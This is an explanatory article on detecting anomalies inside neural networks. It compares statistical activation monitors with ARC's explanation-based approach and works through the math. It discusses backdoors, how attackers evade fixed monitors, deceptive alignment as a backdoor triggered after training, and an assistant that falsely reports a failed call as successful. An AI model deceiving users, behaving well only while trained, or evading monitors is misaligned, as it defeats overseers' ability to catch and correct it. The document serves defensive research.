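# Explanation-based and statistical anomaly detection under adversarial pressure

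## What the two kinds of detector check

Anomaly detection for neural networks means monitoring a trained network while it runs and flagging cases where something inside it looks wrong. A network computes its output through many intermediate numbers, called activations, and a detector can read all of them. People can often check whether an output is correct, but they have far fewer ways to check how the network produced it, and an output that looks right can come from a process nobody intended. Researchers have tried two approaches. A statistical detector learns what activations usually look like and flags unusual ones. An explanation-based detector starts from an explanation of why the network usually gives a certain output and flags outputs that the explanation does not cover. Debate about the two approaches is largely over which is harder to fool when someone is trying to get an anomaly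 past the detector.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the standard illustration, a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and a machine-learning model predicts what they will show over the next hour. Suppose the model predicts a diamond on every screen. This could be because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake, and the model correctly predicts the resulting picture. The predicted pictures can be identical in both cases, but in the second, the model's computations contain a fact that the owners would badly want to know and that the pictures do not show. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such facts out of the model. The problem remains open, and Friedl et al. (2026) have tried to make it formally precise with causal influence diagrams.

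Paul Christiano extended the example in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mostly on theory. He starts with cases where the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, and asks why the model, given its weights and inputs, predicts a diamond. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that the picture stays the same because the cameras keep catching light from an arrangement of atoms that does not move.

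If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture stays the same even though the atoms moved. The usual explanation no longer applies, because the picture is stable for a different reason: the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. ARC extends the example to a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom. The explanation still fails, because atoms normally stay put when disturbances are too small to shift them, whereas here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave everything where it was. This argument depends on a workable notion of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have and hoped to build out of heuristic reasoning.

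### The task

ARC states the general problem in terms of a function $f$ that takes an input and returns a number. The function combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. The defender, who runs the detector, has a trusted set $D$ of inputs on which the model behaves well for acceptable reasons. On $D$ the value of $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Then a new input $x^*$ arrives, and the defender wants to know how much of the deviation

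$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$, and how much comes from something new. A mechanistic anomaly is a case where the model produces an output for a reason that did not account for such outputs on the trusted set.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, assume that the defender has a trained network and some trusted samples, but does not have the training data and does not know how training went or what kind of anomaly to expect. In their example, an image classifier that answers "airplane" may have responded to the features of an airplane or to a small checkerboard pattern that someone trained it to associate with that label.

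The task is hard because the defender lacks labelled anomalies. With a few thousand labelled cases of tampering, the defender could train an ordinary classifier to recognise more of them, but the worrying cases are the ones nobody has seen yet. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) distinguish two versions of the problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. In the online version, the defender trains the detector on the trusted set alone, and the detector has to catch bad behaviour the first time it occurs. In the offline version, the defender also has a batch of unlabelled new inputs, some of them anomalous, which suits a developer who is content to improve the detector gradually.

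The definition does not require a theft or any other bad outcome. In one of ARC's examples from everyday language modelling, a model may write that a character screams because it represents the character as either scared or excited. In another, the model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two propositions is true, and either proposition could be the reason. If a detector's trusted set contains only one of the two mechanisms in an example, the detector should flag the other, even though it is harmless.

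### Scores, false alarms and misses

Both kinds of detector usually produce an anomaly score, and the defender picks a threshold above which to flag a case. A lower threshold misses fewer anomalies but causes more false alarms, where the detector flags a normal case. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. For example, if three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalous inputs score 3 and 5, the anomalous input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

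A high AUROC can overstate how well a detector works in practice. A detector that catches every anomaly and flags only 1% of normal inputs has an AUROC of at least 0.99, but if one input in 100,000 is anomalous, it raises about a thousand false alarms for every anomaly it finds. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, identifies the need for very low rates of both false alarms and missed anomalies as a particular difficulty of anomaly detection in cybersecurity. The AUROC also averages over the anomalies the experimenter chose for the test, whereas an attacker may need only one that the detector misses.

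### Where the two kinds disagree

A statistical detector checks whether the activations are typical, while an explanation-based detector checks whether the usual reason accounts for the output.

Answering the first question requires only data. The defender records activations on $D$, fits a distribution to them (often a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve) and flags new inputs whose activations are unlikely under that distribution. Johnston and colleagues state the assumption behind this method, that anomalous cases will produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier. Answering the second question requires an explanation of how the model's parts produce the output, and a way to check whether that explanation still accounts for the output at $x^*$.

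The method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues falls between the two. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights, without using activations, and after each change records the loss on the trusted samples and on the new input. For the new input, the loss measures how far the changed model departs from the original model's own answer. If the losses rise and fall together, the model presumably uses the same mechanisms for both. If the loss on the new input doesn't follow the loss on the trusted samples, the method flags the input. This is closer to the second question, since it tests whether trusted cases can account for the output, but the defender never learns what the mechanism is.

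The two kinds of detector will probably agree in many cases, since a strange computation tends to produce strange activations. But they can disagree, because, as ARC notes, a model may handle an outlier in the normal way or behave anomalously on an innocuous input. Suppose the lights in the vault fail and the emergency lighting turns everything red. No trusted case looked like that, so the activations may be far from the fitted distribution, and a statistical detector would then flag the case. But the model still predicts a diamond because the diamond is staying where it is, so an explanation-based detector should let the case pass. Johnston and colleagues' experiments include a milder version of this problem. Their trusted questions are easy and their test questions are hard, so a detector that reacts to difficulty itself will raise false alarms.

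The opposite disagreement is more dangerous. The input looks ordinary and the activations stay within their usual range, but the model produces the output in a new way. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It examines the GAPERON family of language models, whose developers deliberately trained them to respond to harmless hidden triggers. The paper argues that if hidden behaviour of this kind runs through a model's normal machinery instead of creating its own, a search for out-of-distribution activations can miss it. That is not enough to conclude that explanation-based detection does better.

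An explanation that only lists which parts of the model produce the output would also cover the hijacked case. To exclude that case, the explanation has to include what normally activates those parts.

### Adversarial pressure

Adversarial pressure is anything that pushes an anomaly towards the cases the detector misses. The simplest source is a person who chooses the input. NIST uses the term "evasion" for attacks that alter a normal input, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model gives the output the attacker wants. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an alteration that also keeps the anomaly score low. Evasion can be unsophisticated, as in a case NIST describes where attackers targeted a commercial phishing-page detector by cropping, masking or blurring images.

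Other attackers tamper with the model itself by slipping examples into the training data, editing the weights or changing the training code. They typically want a backdoor, a change that alters the model's behaviour on rare inputs that carry a trigger and leaves it almost intact on ordinary inputs. In BadNets, which NIST describes as the first backdoor poisoning attack, Gu and colleagues in 2017 added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to assign that class to any image with the patch. An attacker who uses a backdoor has to plant it first and present the trigger later.

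Backdoors are also convenient for research because the experimenter knows which outputs come from a second mechanism. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cannot readily obtain a model that reasons deceptively without anyone having built it to, so they use backdoors as a stand-in.

Adversarial pressure can also arise without an outside attacker. Deceptive alignment is the hypothesis that a model could reason about its own training and perform well until it finds clues that training is over, so that it can act differently afterwards. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats this as a special kind of backdoor whose trigger is a clue that training has ended (a "defection trigger"). Ordinary training would have produced the backdoor, so the training process takes the place of the adversary. ARC acknowledges that it is hard to decide what this adversary can do, because an adversary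 without constraints always wins and any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

There is still some reason to hope that a detector could catch such a model. ARC imagines a video predictor that answers honestly during training in order to survive it. Its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After deployment, its answers begin to vary for strategic reasons, so a different mechanism drives the variation even though the same parts of the network are involved.

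### Who moves first

A defender who has already seen an attack can build a detector for it, so success against that attack proves little. ARC proposes a harder test, in which the defender commits to a detection algorithm before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. ARC would count reliable wins under those rules as meaningful evidence that people can distinguish the mechanisms inside a model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the same order in a formal game where the attacker knows the detection strategy. The defender commits to the algorithm but not to all its settings, because the algorithm can still examine the altered model.

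Defences tested only against weak or fixed attacks have often failed against stronger or adapted ones. NIST cites one evaluation in which researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another in which researchers circumvented thirteen defences with attacks adapted to them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that attackers have repeatedly broken apparently robust language-model defences by optimising against the configuration in use. A developer who deploys a fixed detector should expect attackers to optimise against it too.

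### Runtime detection and inspection at rest

Runtime detection judges a particular input as the model processes it. The alternative is to inspect the model at rest, without a suspicious input to examine. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, contestants received a model and had to determine whether it contained a backdoor, or construct an input that would activate it. A runtime defender already has the trigger, if there is one, and only has to recognise it. Christiano, in ARC's post, expects this to be "radically easier". Inspection at rest is harder because it can require finding one rule that responds to a handful of inputs among an astronomical number, and the rule may never operate during the inspection. When a trigger arrives at runtime, the rule is operating and the defender can watch the computation it drives.

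In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection can detect, even with full access to the model. Christiano and colleagues give that result as their reason for concentrating on runtime detection. The same 2022 paper also describes a runtime defence, which averages the model's output over random perturbations of the input and works if the model is smooth enough. But ARC finds that runtime detection is also computationally infeasible in the worst case.

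The warning also comes late, because the detector flags a dangerous input when the model is already handling it. ARC suggests shutting the system down at that point and retraining it on the flagged case. This would not be enough in some high-stakes settings, either because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or because nobody can provide adequate supervision for that case.

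## The case for modelling the distribution of activations

Statistical detectors already run on large language models, and they don't require an explanation of how those models work. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to six models of 1.5 to 26 billion parameters using only examples of safe behaviour. On each of the five larger models, the best detector reached an AUROC above 0.9 at identifying harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. To build an explanation-based detector, researchers must first define what an explanation is. In a post on empirical research into mechanistic anomaly detection, Erik Jenner writes that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

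Statistical detectors also read the model's internal state, which can contain information that a monitor reading only the output would miss. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

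*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a novelty detector can catch what a trained classifier misses. Every function call in the training data succeeds and carries the label "safe". Later a call fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The safety classifier passes the conversation because it has learned that function calls are safe, while a detector that measures distance from the training data flags the unfamiliar error. Adding detectors of unusual activations and improbable text raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%, a bigger gain than from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. But the activations in that benchmark come from a monitoring model that reads the conversation, not from the model that wrote it, so the result is better evidence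 for looking for novelty than for reading a deployed model's internals.

### From trusted inputs to a threshold

The defender begins by choosing which activations to record. Most language models are transformers, which carry a vector of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector. Chen and colleagues recorded this vector at one layer, between the 20th and the 30th depending on the model. They wanted a layer deep enough for safety-relevant features to have emerged, but not so deep that the vector had become specialised for choosing the next word.

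Monitoring a single layer may not be enough. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal of a backdoor appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3 and the late layers of Gemma-2, so its detector monitors every layer. The detector reads the last token of the prompt, so it can give a warning before the model writes anything, whereas Chen and colleagues read the last token of the finished response.

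Next, the defender runs the model on the trusted set and stores a vector $x$ for each input. Chen and colleagues used about 206,000 safe examples per model. The simplest distribution to fit is a Gaussian, which requires only the mean vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and how closely each pair of activations moves together. The anomaly score of a new input is then its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

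$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance, introduced in 1936, is the number of standard deviations from the mean when applied to a single activation. For several activations, it also accounts for their correlations.

Suppose a detector monitors two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

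For the vector $(2, 2)$ the squared distance is $(4 - 7.2 + 4)/0.19 \approx 4.21$, so the score is about 2.05. For $(1, -1)$ it is $(1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20$, so the score is about 4.47. The second vector is half as long as the first but scores more than twice as high, because its entries have opposite signs and these two activations nearly always rise and fall together. Neither entry is unusual by itself. A detector that ignored the correlation would give scores of 2.83 and 1.41, ranking the first vector as more anomalous. As Erik Jenner points out, many detectors can also show what made an input unusual, which in this example would be the direction in which the two activations move apart.

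The defender still needs a threshold. If the two activations follow this Gaussian, about 12% of normal cases lie further out than $(2, 2)$, but only about one in 22,000 lies further out than $(1, -1)$. A threshold of about 3.03 flags 1% of normal cases, so it passes the first vector and flags the second. Real activations may not follow a Gaussian, so it is safer to set the threshold from scores on normal cases. Feng and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest either fixing the false-alarm rate on the trusted set, for instance at 5%, or updating the threshold using running statistics of the scores in deployment. Mallen and colleagues say the right threshold depends on the relative costs of false alarms and misses, and may be hard to set when the trusted set contains only easy questions.

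Scoring takes little computation. For a vector of 4,096 activations, the formula takes about 17 million multiplications, whereas a model with eight billion parameters needs roughly eight billion to process a single token. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, whose own method needs many passes through the model, propose running an activation monitor with a low threshold on everything and using their method only on the cases it flags.

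### The problem of many dimensions

Fitting the distribution is harder than scoring. With 4,096 activations, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 4,096 examples or fewer cannot be inverted. Johnston and colleagues had too few examples for one of their detectors, so they kept only the directions in which the trusted data varied.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* scores the changes from one layer to the next, $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, where $h_\ell$ is the vector that layer $\ell$ produces. It ignores the correlations within each layer, which discards the information that exposed $(1, -1)$ in the example. But it divides each number's deviation by that number's standard deviation, which still gives extra weight to numbers that normally vary little, and the paper reports that the clearest anomalies appear in those numbers. The detector then combines the scores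 from all the layers into one.

Anomaly detection without labelled anomalies also has a reputation for working badly in high dimensions, and Chen and colleagues try to explain why it works here. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation vector with a few active features from a large dictionary. In some of their models, 4,096 activations become 16,384 possible features, of which about 100 are active on a typical input. Similar inputs tend to share active features. When the researchers sorted safe inputs into clusters, about 20 directions accounted for 90% of the variation within a typical cluster in three of the models.

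They also prove a bound on how often a detector fitted to a finite sample disagrees with its ideal version on new safe inputs. The number of examples needed to pick out the relevant features grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size. The theorem only partly explains why these detectors succeed, because it takes the autoencoder as given and leaves the errors from clustering as separate terms.

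### What the variants treat as normal

A single Gaussian treats normal activations as one cloud around one centre. That may poorly describe the activations of a model that handles poetry, arithmetic and code, so some defenders fit a mixture of several Gaussians. Others use a more flexible density model, which learns how probable each activation vector is. Johnston and colleagues tried a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible map from activations to variables with a simple distribution. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators, on one billion activation vectors. They used these models to steer language models and find interpretable features, so their experiments don't show how well such a model would detect anomalies. Each vector comes from a single token,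 so the models learn nothing about how activations change across a sentence.

An autoencoder gives a different definition of normal. It squeezes a vector through a restricted description and tries to rebuild it, and the anomaly score is the size of the error:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert$$

Here $E$ produces the description and $D$ rebuilds the vector from it. A vector counts as normal if the autoencoder has learned to rebuild it. One of Chen and colleagues' two main detectors works this way, with a separately adapted autoencoder for each cluster of safe inputs. A strange vector can still get a low score if the autoencoder rebuilds it well.

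The local outlier factor, which Johnston and colleagues also tried, compares a point with its neighbours. It is high when the point's neighbourhood is much sparser than those of the nearest trusted points. A distance that is normal in a loose cluster can therefore be suspicious near a tight one. Johnston and colleagues also use a cruder score, which counts the sparse-autoencoder features that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted set.

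The choice among these options may matter less than it seems. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across datasets and layers. The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on activations succeeded and failed on nearly the same datasets and layers, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and the count of new features was 0.99.

### Fitting a distribution to attributions

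The Mahalanobis detector's correlation was only 0.60 with a detector that used attributions instead of activations. An attribution measures how much a part of the network contributed to the output. Johnston and colleagues gave models yes-or-no questions and took as the output $f$ the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". They then estimated how much $f$ would change if an attention head, one of the components that move information between tokens, produced its average activation $\bar{a}_h$ instead of its actual activation $a_h$. A standard approximation is

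$$(\bar{a}_h - a_h)^\top \nabla_{a_h} f$$

where the gradient $\nabla_{a_h} f$ measures how sensitive the output is to that head. Each layer then yields a list of effects, one per head, and the defender fits a distribution to these lists just as they would to activations.

This feature is more closely related to why the model gave its answer. A head with an ordinary activation can still have an unusual effect, because the effect depends on what later layers do with the activation. The list of effects also roughly divides the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ among parts of the network, which is close to what ARC wants. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, attribution detectors did worse overall than activation detectors, but in some cases they scored modestly above chance when activation detectors did not.

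Attribution detectors fall between the explanation-based and statistical approaches because their final judgement is still statistical. The detector learns how much certain heads usually contribute, but not why. It may therefore raise a false alarm when the usual mechanism operates more strongly than it ever did on the trusted set, and it accepts a new mechanism that works through the same heads in the usual amounts.

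In *FACADE*, Pai, Carranza and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar method for circuits, the subnetworks that carry out particular computations. The method would find the circuits behind common patterns of activation, fit a distribution over the circuits' effects and flag outliers. The paper is a short workshop proposal without experimental results.

### The accepted region

All these detectors reduce the network's activity to some statistic $T(x)$, which may be a vector of activations, a reconstruction error or a list of attributions. They then compute a score from $T(x)$ and compare it with a threshold $\tau$. The inputs that pass form an accepted region:

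$$A = \{x : s(T(x)) \le \tau\}$$

Once the defender has chosen $T$, $s$ and $\tau$, the region is fixed. Any two inputs with the same value of $T$ get the same score, however differently the model processed them, so the detector accepts every anomaly that leaves the statistic typical. In the two-activation example, $(2, 2)$ passes with a score of 2.05. The usual cause may have raised both activations together, or something new may have set each of them to 2. The score is the same either way, because the fitting procedure did not connect typical values to acceptable reasons for them.

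*AP-OOD* (2026) considers detectors that average a model's vectors over all the tokens in a text before computing the Mahalanobis distance. In its toy example, normal and anomalous sequences have the same average, so the distance cannot separate them. Suppose one entry of the vectors stays near 0 throughout a normal text, while in an anomalous text it is 5 for half the tokens and −5 for the other half. Its average is about 0 in both texts, so more trusted data would improve the estimate of the distribution of averages but wouldn't help tell the two texts apart.

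Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density model supports anomaly detection only under strong assumptions that people usually leave unstated. This is because probability densities depend on how the data is represented. For example, suppose a defender replaces each value of a single activation with its percentile in the trusted distribution. Barring ties, this loses no information, but percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the density is now the same everywhere and no value looks less likely than any other. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same under a change of units or any other reversible linear change, but it can change under a nonlinear one like this. A defender's judgement that an activation is unlikely therefore depends on an earlier choice about which differences between activations matter.

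Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in their theory. They treat how accurately a detector learns the geometry of safe inputs as a separate question from whether that geometry distinguishes safe inputs from unsafe ones. They say that local sparsity alone cannot determine the answer to the second question, which depends on what the unsafe inputs are like.

### Richer statistics and a working model

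Defenders of the statistical approach can reply that an accepted region need not be large. With the two activations above, a detector that ignores the correlation and flags 1% of normal cases accepts a circle with an area of about 40. The Mahalanobis detector also flags 1% of normal cases but accepts an ellipse with an area of about 12.6, which excludes the vector $(1, -1)$ that the circle includes. Adding layers, tokens and attributions can exclude more anomalies in the same way. A smaller region makes the detector more likely to catch an anomaly that nobody has designed to evade it, and this may be enough for many accidents and crude attacks.

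Besides keeping the statistic typical, an attacker who plants a backdoor has to leave the model working on ordinary inputs, or the owner will notice that something is wrong. Lyons Keenan and colleagues develop this point by distinguishing weight changes that quickly harm performance on trusted data from those that hardly affect it. A hidden mechanism that relied on the harmful kind would probably show up in ordinary testing, so it has to rely mainly on the other kind. The attacker therefore has to meet several requirements with one set of weights, and each statistic the defender adds is another requirement.

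This makes the attacker's job harder but not necessarily impossible. The model must keep working on ordinary inputs, but that requirement does not determine what its activations look like when the trigger arrives. Nor does it apply to an attacker who only chooses the input and does not modify the model. A large network also has so many weights and activations that many ways of producing the same output may pass every check the defender has thought of. Attackers have evaded activation monitors in experiments, and even in a small Boolean formula all the gates can look typical during an unusual computation.

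The accepted region can't shrink indefinitely, because it has to hold nearly all normal cases, including those missing from the trusted set. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to their tests. On three of the six models, one of their main detectors then ranked unsafe inputs below harmless ones more often than above them. They largely fixed this by adjusting the scores using labels for 1% of the unsafe and unfamiliar harmless examples, but a defender waiting for the first anomaly has no unsafe examples to label. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data after people have reviewed them, which reduces false alarms by enlarging the accepted region again.

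## The case for asking whether the usual explanation applies

A statistical detector accepts any input whose statistic looks typical, so the defender needs a statistic that changes whenever something goes wrong. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons to doubt that raw activations provide one. A simple search for outliers treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although some directions influence the model's behaviour much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance weights directions according to how much they vary on the trusted set, which may not match how much they influence behaviour. A search for outliers may also fail if the difference between normal and anomalous cases isn't a linear function of the activations, and Neyman doesn't want to assume that it is.

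Neyman, a researcher at ARC, would have the defender first look for features of the activations, such as the product of three activations, that explain why the model does well on the trusted set. The defender then uses the same features to predict how well the model does on the new input. Running the model would give the result directly, but the prediction shows whether the features account for it. If they don't, the model got its result in some other way, and the detector flags the input.

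### From a pattern to its explanation

Christiano's 2022 proposal begins with a pattern in the model's predictions. A picture of a diamond is a very specific arrangement of millions of pixels, and it stays consistent across camera angles and from one frame to the next. A model with arbitrary outputs would almost never produce this. ARC wants a mechanistic explanation of the pattern, which shows how these weights produce it on this distribution of inputs. It contrasts this with a teleological explanation, such as that the model predicts diamonds because its developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds tend to stay put. The defender shouldn't need to know how training went, because the weights already determine what the model computes.

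ARC writes $\pi$ for this explanation, whose content depends on the model. One predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they keep their properties, while another might derive the diamond's stability from a detailed simulation of physics. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complicated model predicts stable diamonds, so it hopes to write $\pi$ as a heuristic argument, which is formal but open to revision.

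ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the idea to a much simpler world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and change by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across it. In a version ARC suggests for experiments, one sensor reads the cell at position (25, 25) and another reads the cell at (75, 75). A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 200 steps to travel between the sensors.

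Suppose each of two sensors detects a live cell on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, the second would detect one exactly 200 steps after the first on about 0.0001% of steps. If this happens on 0.01% of steps, it is a hundred times more common than independence predicts, and gliders that cross from one sensor to the other would explain the excess. Suppose instead that two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings are the same as if one glider had crossed both, but the usual explanation doesn't apply because nothing travelled between the sensors.

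For a neural network, the defender wants to know how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms in $\pi$. Suppose $f$ is a safety score that averages 0.70 on the trusted set, and a new input scores 0.95. The defender lets the mechanisms in $\pi$ respond to the new input while holding everything else at its average on the trusted set, and the score is 0.74. The usual mechanisms then account for 0.04 of the 0.25 deviation, or 16%, and the other 84% needs a different explanation.

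### Why this should be harder to fool

To pass an explanation-based detector, an attacker has to produce the output through the mechanism that normally produces it, and doing so may defeat the purpose of the attack. ARC suspects that a robber can't steal the diamond while the cameras still show it for the normal reason. If the cameras are still catching light from the same undisturbed diamond, it seems fair to say the robber hasn't stolen it.

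ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* makes a more general version of this argument. Sensors normally agree because they all reflect the same world, but after successful tampering they agree because someone designed false readings to look coherent. A more skilful attacker can make the false readings more convincing, but they will still be coherent for a different reason than usual.

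The perfect replica is a good test of the argument because every later measurement of the diamond comes out the same. If $\pi$ only includes the fact that the atoms keep the same arrangement from frame to frame, the swap passes, because this is equally true of the replica. The arrangement normally persists because disturbances are too small to shift the atoms. That isn't true of the swap, so to catch it, $\pi$ also has to include this reason.

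The owner of a diamond might not care about a swap that no measurement could reveal, but ARC uses the diamond as a stand-in for people who appear to be safe, where a substitution would matter a great deal. The replica also shows how much $\pi$ must explain for the argument to work. An attacker can exploit any step that is merely assumed in $\pi$, so $\pi$ must include a reason for every step at which someone could interfere. The model must also represent the interference, because if it predicts a diamond without any trace of the swap in its computation, there is no second mechanism to find.

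Ramana Kumar raised a different worry in the comments on the proposal. $\pi$ describes circuits in a network, and these circuits needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a diamond staying in place. They may only behave that way on the trusted inputs. On a new input, the same circuits could produce the same prediction even though the diamond has gone, and $\pi$ would still account for the prediction. Christiano replied in the ARC discussion that the detector would consider every part of $\pi$ that is enough to explain the trusted cases, rather than relying on $\pi$ as a whole, and would flag the new input if even one of these parts failed to explain it. He asked for a concrete case in which none of these parts would fail, and said he tentatively thought there wasn't one.

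Lyons Keenan and colleagues already claim this kind of robustness for a working method, which compares losses under small weight changes. In a summary, they describe it as free of assumptions that attackers can game. ARC's argument doesn't support a claim that strong, because an attacker who knows about the test could try to make a new mechanism's losses follow the trusted ones.

### The detection rule

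The argument so far assumes that $\pi$ describes a single mechanism. In practice, many mechanisms may make the diamond appear safe, and some may be bad. Even a carefully prepared trusted set might contain a little tampering, which a good explanation of the model's behaviour would then include, so the defender can't rely only on checking whether $\pi$ applies.

ARC's solution uses the fact that the defender knows roughly how rare the bad reasons are, without knowing which ones they are. The rule has four steps:

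1. Find an explanation $\pi$ of the behaviour on the trusted set.
2. Choose a number $\varepsilon$ larger than the total share of the behaviour that could be due to bad reasons.
3. Call a sub-explanation, which keeps some of the mechanisms in $\pi$ and ignores the rest, plausibly good if it accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on the trusted set.
4. Score the new input by the least that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for, and flag it if the score is low.

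The minimum in the last step makes the rule cautious. Each plausibly good sub-explanation might be the complete set of good reasons. If any of them doesn't explain the new output, the output might be due to something bad, so the defender treats it as if it were.

The rule is easiest to write down when the reasons are disjoint, so that each trusted case has exactly one. Let reason $k$ have share $p_k$ of the trusted cases, with the shares adding up to 1, and let $r_k(x^*)$ be the fraction of the new output that is due to reason $k$. The score is

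$$s(x^*) = \min_{S} \sum_{k \in S} r_k(x^*) \quad \text{over all sets } S \text{ with } \sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Unlike the anomaly scores in earlier examples, this score is suspicious when it is low. A score of 1 means that every candidate explains the output completely, and a score of 0 means that at least one candidate explains none of it.

Suppose the diamond can appear safe for four reasons, and the defender tries three values of $\varepsilon$:

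| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ | $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | $\varepsilon = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.600 | passes | passes | passes |
| A locked door stops a robber | 0.390 | passes | passes | passes |
| A guard stops a robber | 0.009 | passes | passes | flagged |
| A robber feeds old footage to the cameras | 0.001 | passes | flagged | flagged |

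With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, a plausibly good set must cover at least 0.995 of the trusted cases. A set without the old footage still covers 0.999, but a set without the guard covers only 0.991. The old footage is therefore the only reason that can be left out of a plausibly good set. An output due to the old footage scores 0, and any other output scores 1.

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a set has to cover only 0.98. Dropping both the guard and the old footage leaves 0.990, so the defender can now drop either or both. The detector still catches the tampering, but it also raises a false alarm whenever a guard does his job. On new cases like the trusted ones, nine out of ten alarms would be false.

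Setting $\varepsilon$ too low is worse. At 0.0005, a plausibly good set must cover 0.9995, so it can't leave out even the old footage, and the tampering passes. In this example, any value from 0.001 up to just under 0.009 gives the right answer in all four cases. But the defender doesn't know the separate shares of the good and bad reasons, and has to choose $\varepsilon$ from what is known about the trusted set.

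In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, discussed the size of the trusted set. If a model has behaved well in a million cases, it probably doesn't misbehave much more often than once in a million, because otherwise the bad behaviour would have turned up. The defender can then choose a very small $\varepsilon$. This assumes that someone can verify the million cases without relying on the cameras, for instance by opening the vault.

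A small $\varepsilon$ also helps with another kind of false alarm. Suppose a hundred equally common reasons each account for 1% of the trusted cases, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The defender can drop any one of them, so the detector flags every input, including ordinary ones. ARC gives the same example with a billion reasons and considers the problem manageable. Besides making $\varepsilon$ smaller, it suggests asking a planning AI for a set of plans that succeed for the usual reasons in the usual proportions. Such a set doesn't look suspicious, although a single plan that relies on one rare reason does.

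### Terms from a sum

Two mechanisms may contribute to the same output, or may matter only in combination. Xu's description of the rule allows for this. He would require a sub-explanation to account for, say, 99.9% of the variation in the model's behaviour during training. He would become suspicious if the defender could drop a part of the explanation that accounted for only 0.1% of that variation on average, but without which the current output was completely unexplained. That part could be an interaction. If two faults almost never occur together, an explanation that assumes they never do will work nearly as well on the trusted set, but it will fail completely on an output that depends on both.

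The result then depends on which parts of the explanation the defender may drop. ARC says that choosing a sub-explanation has to resemble picking terms from a sum, rather than training a classifier that can arbitrarily sort individual cases into good and bad.

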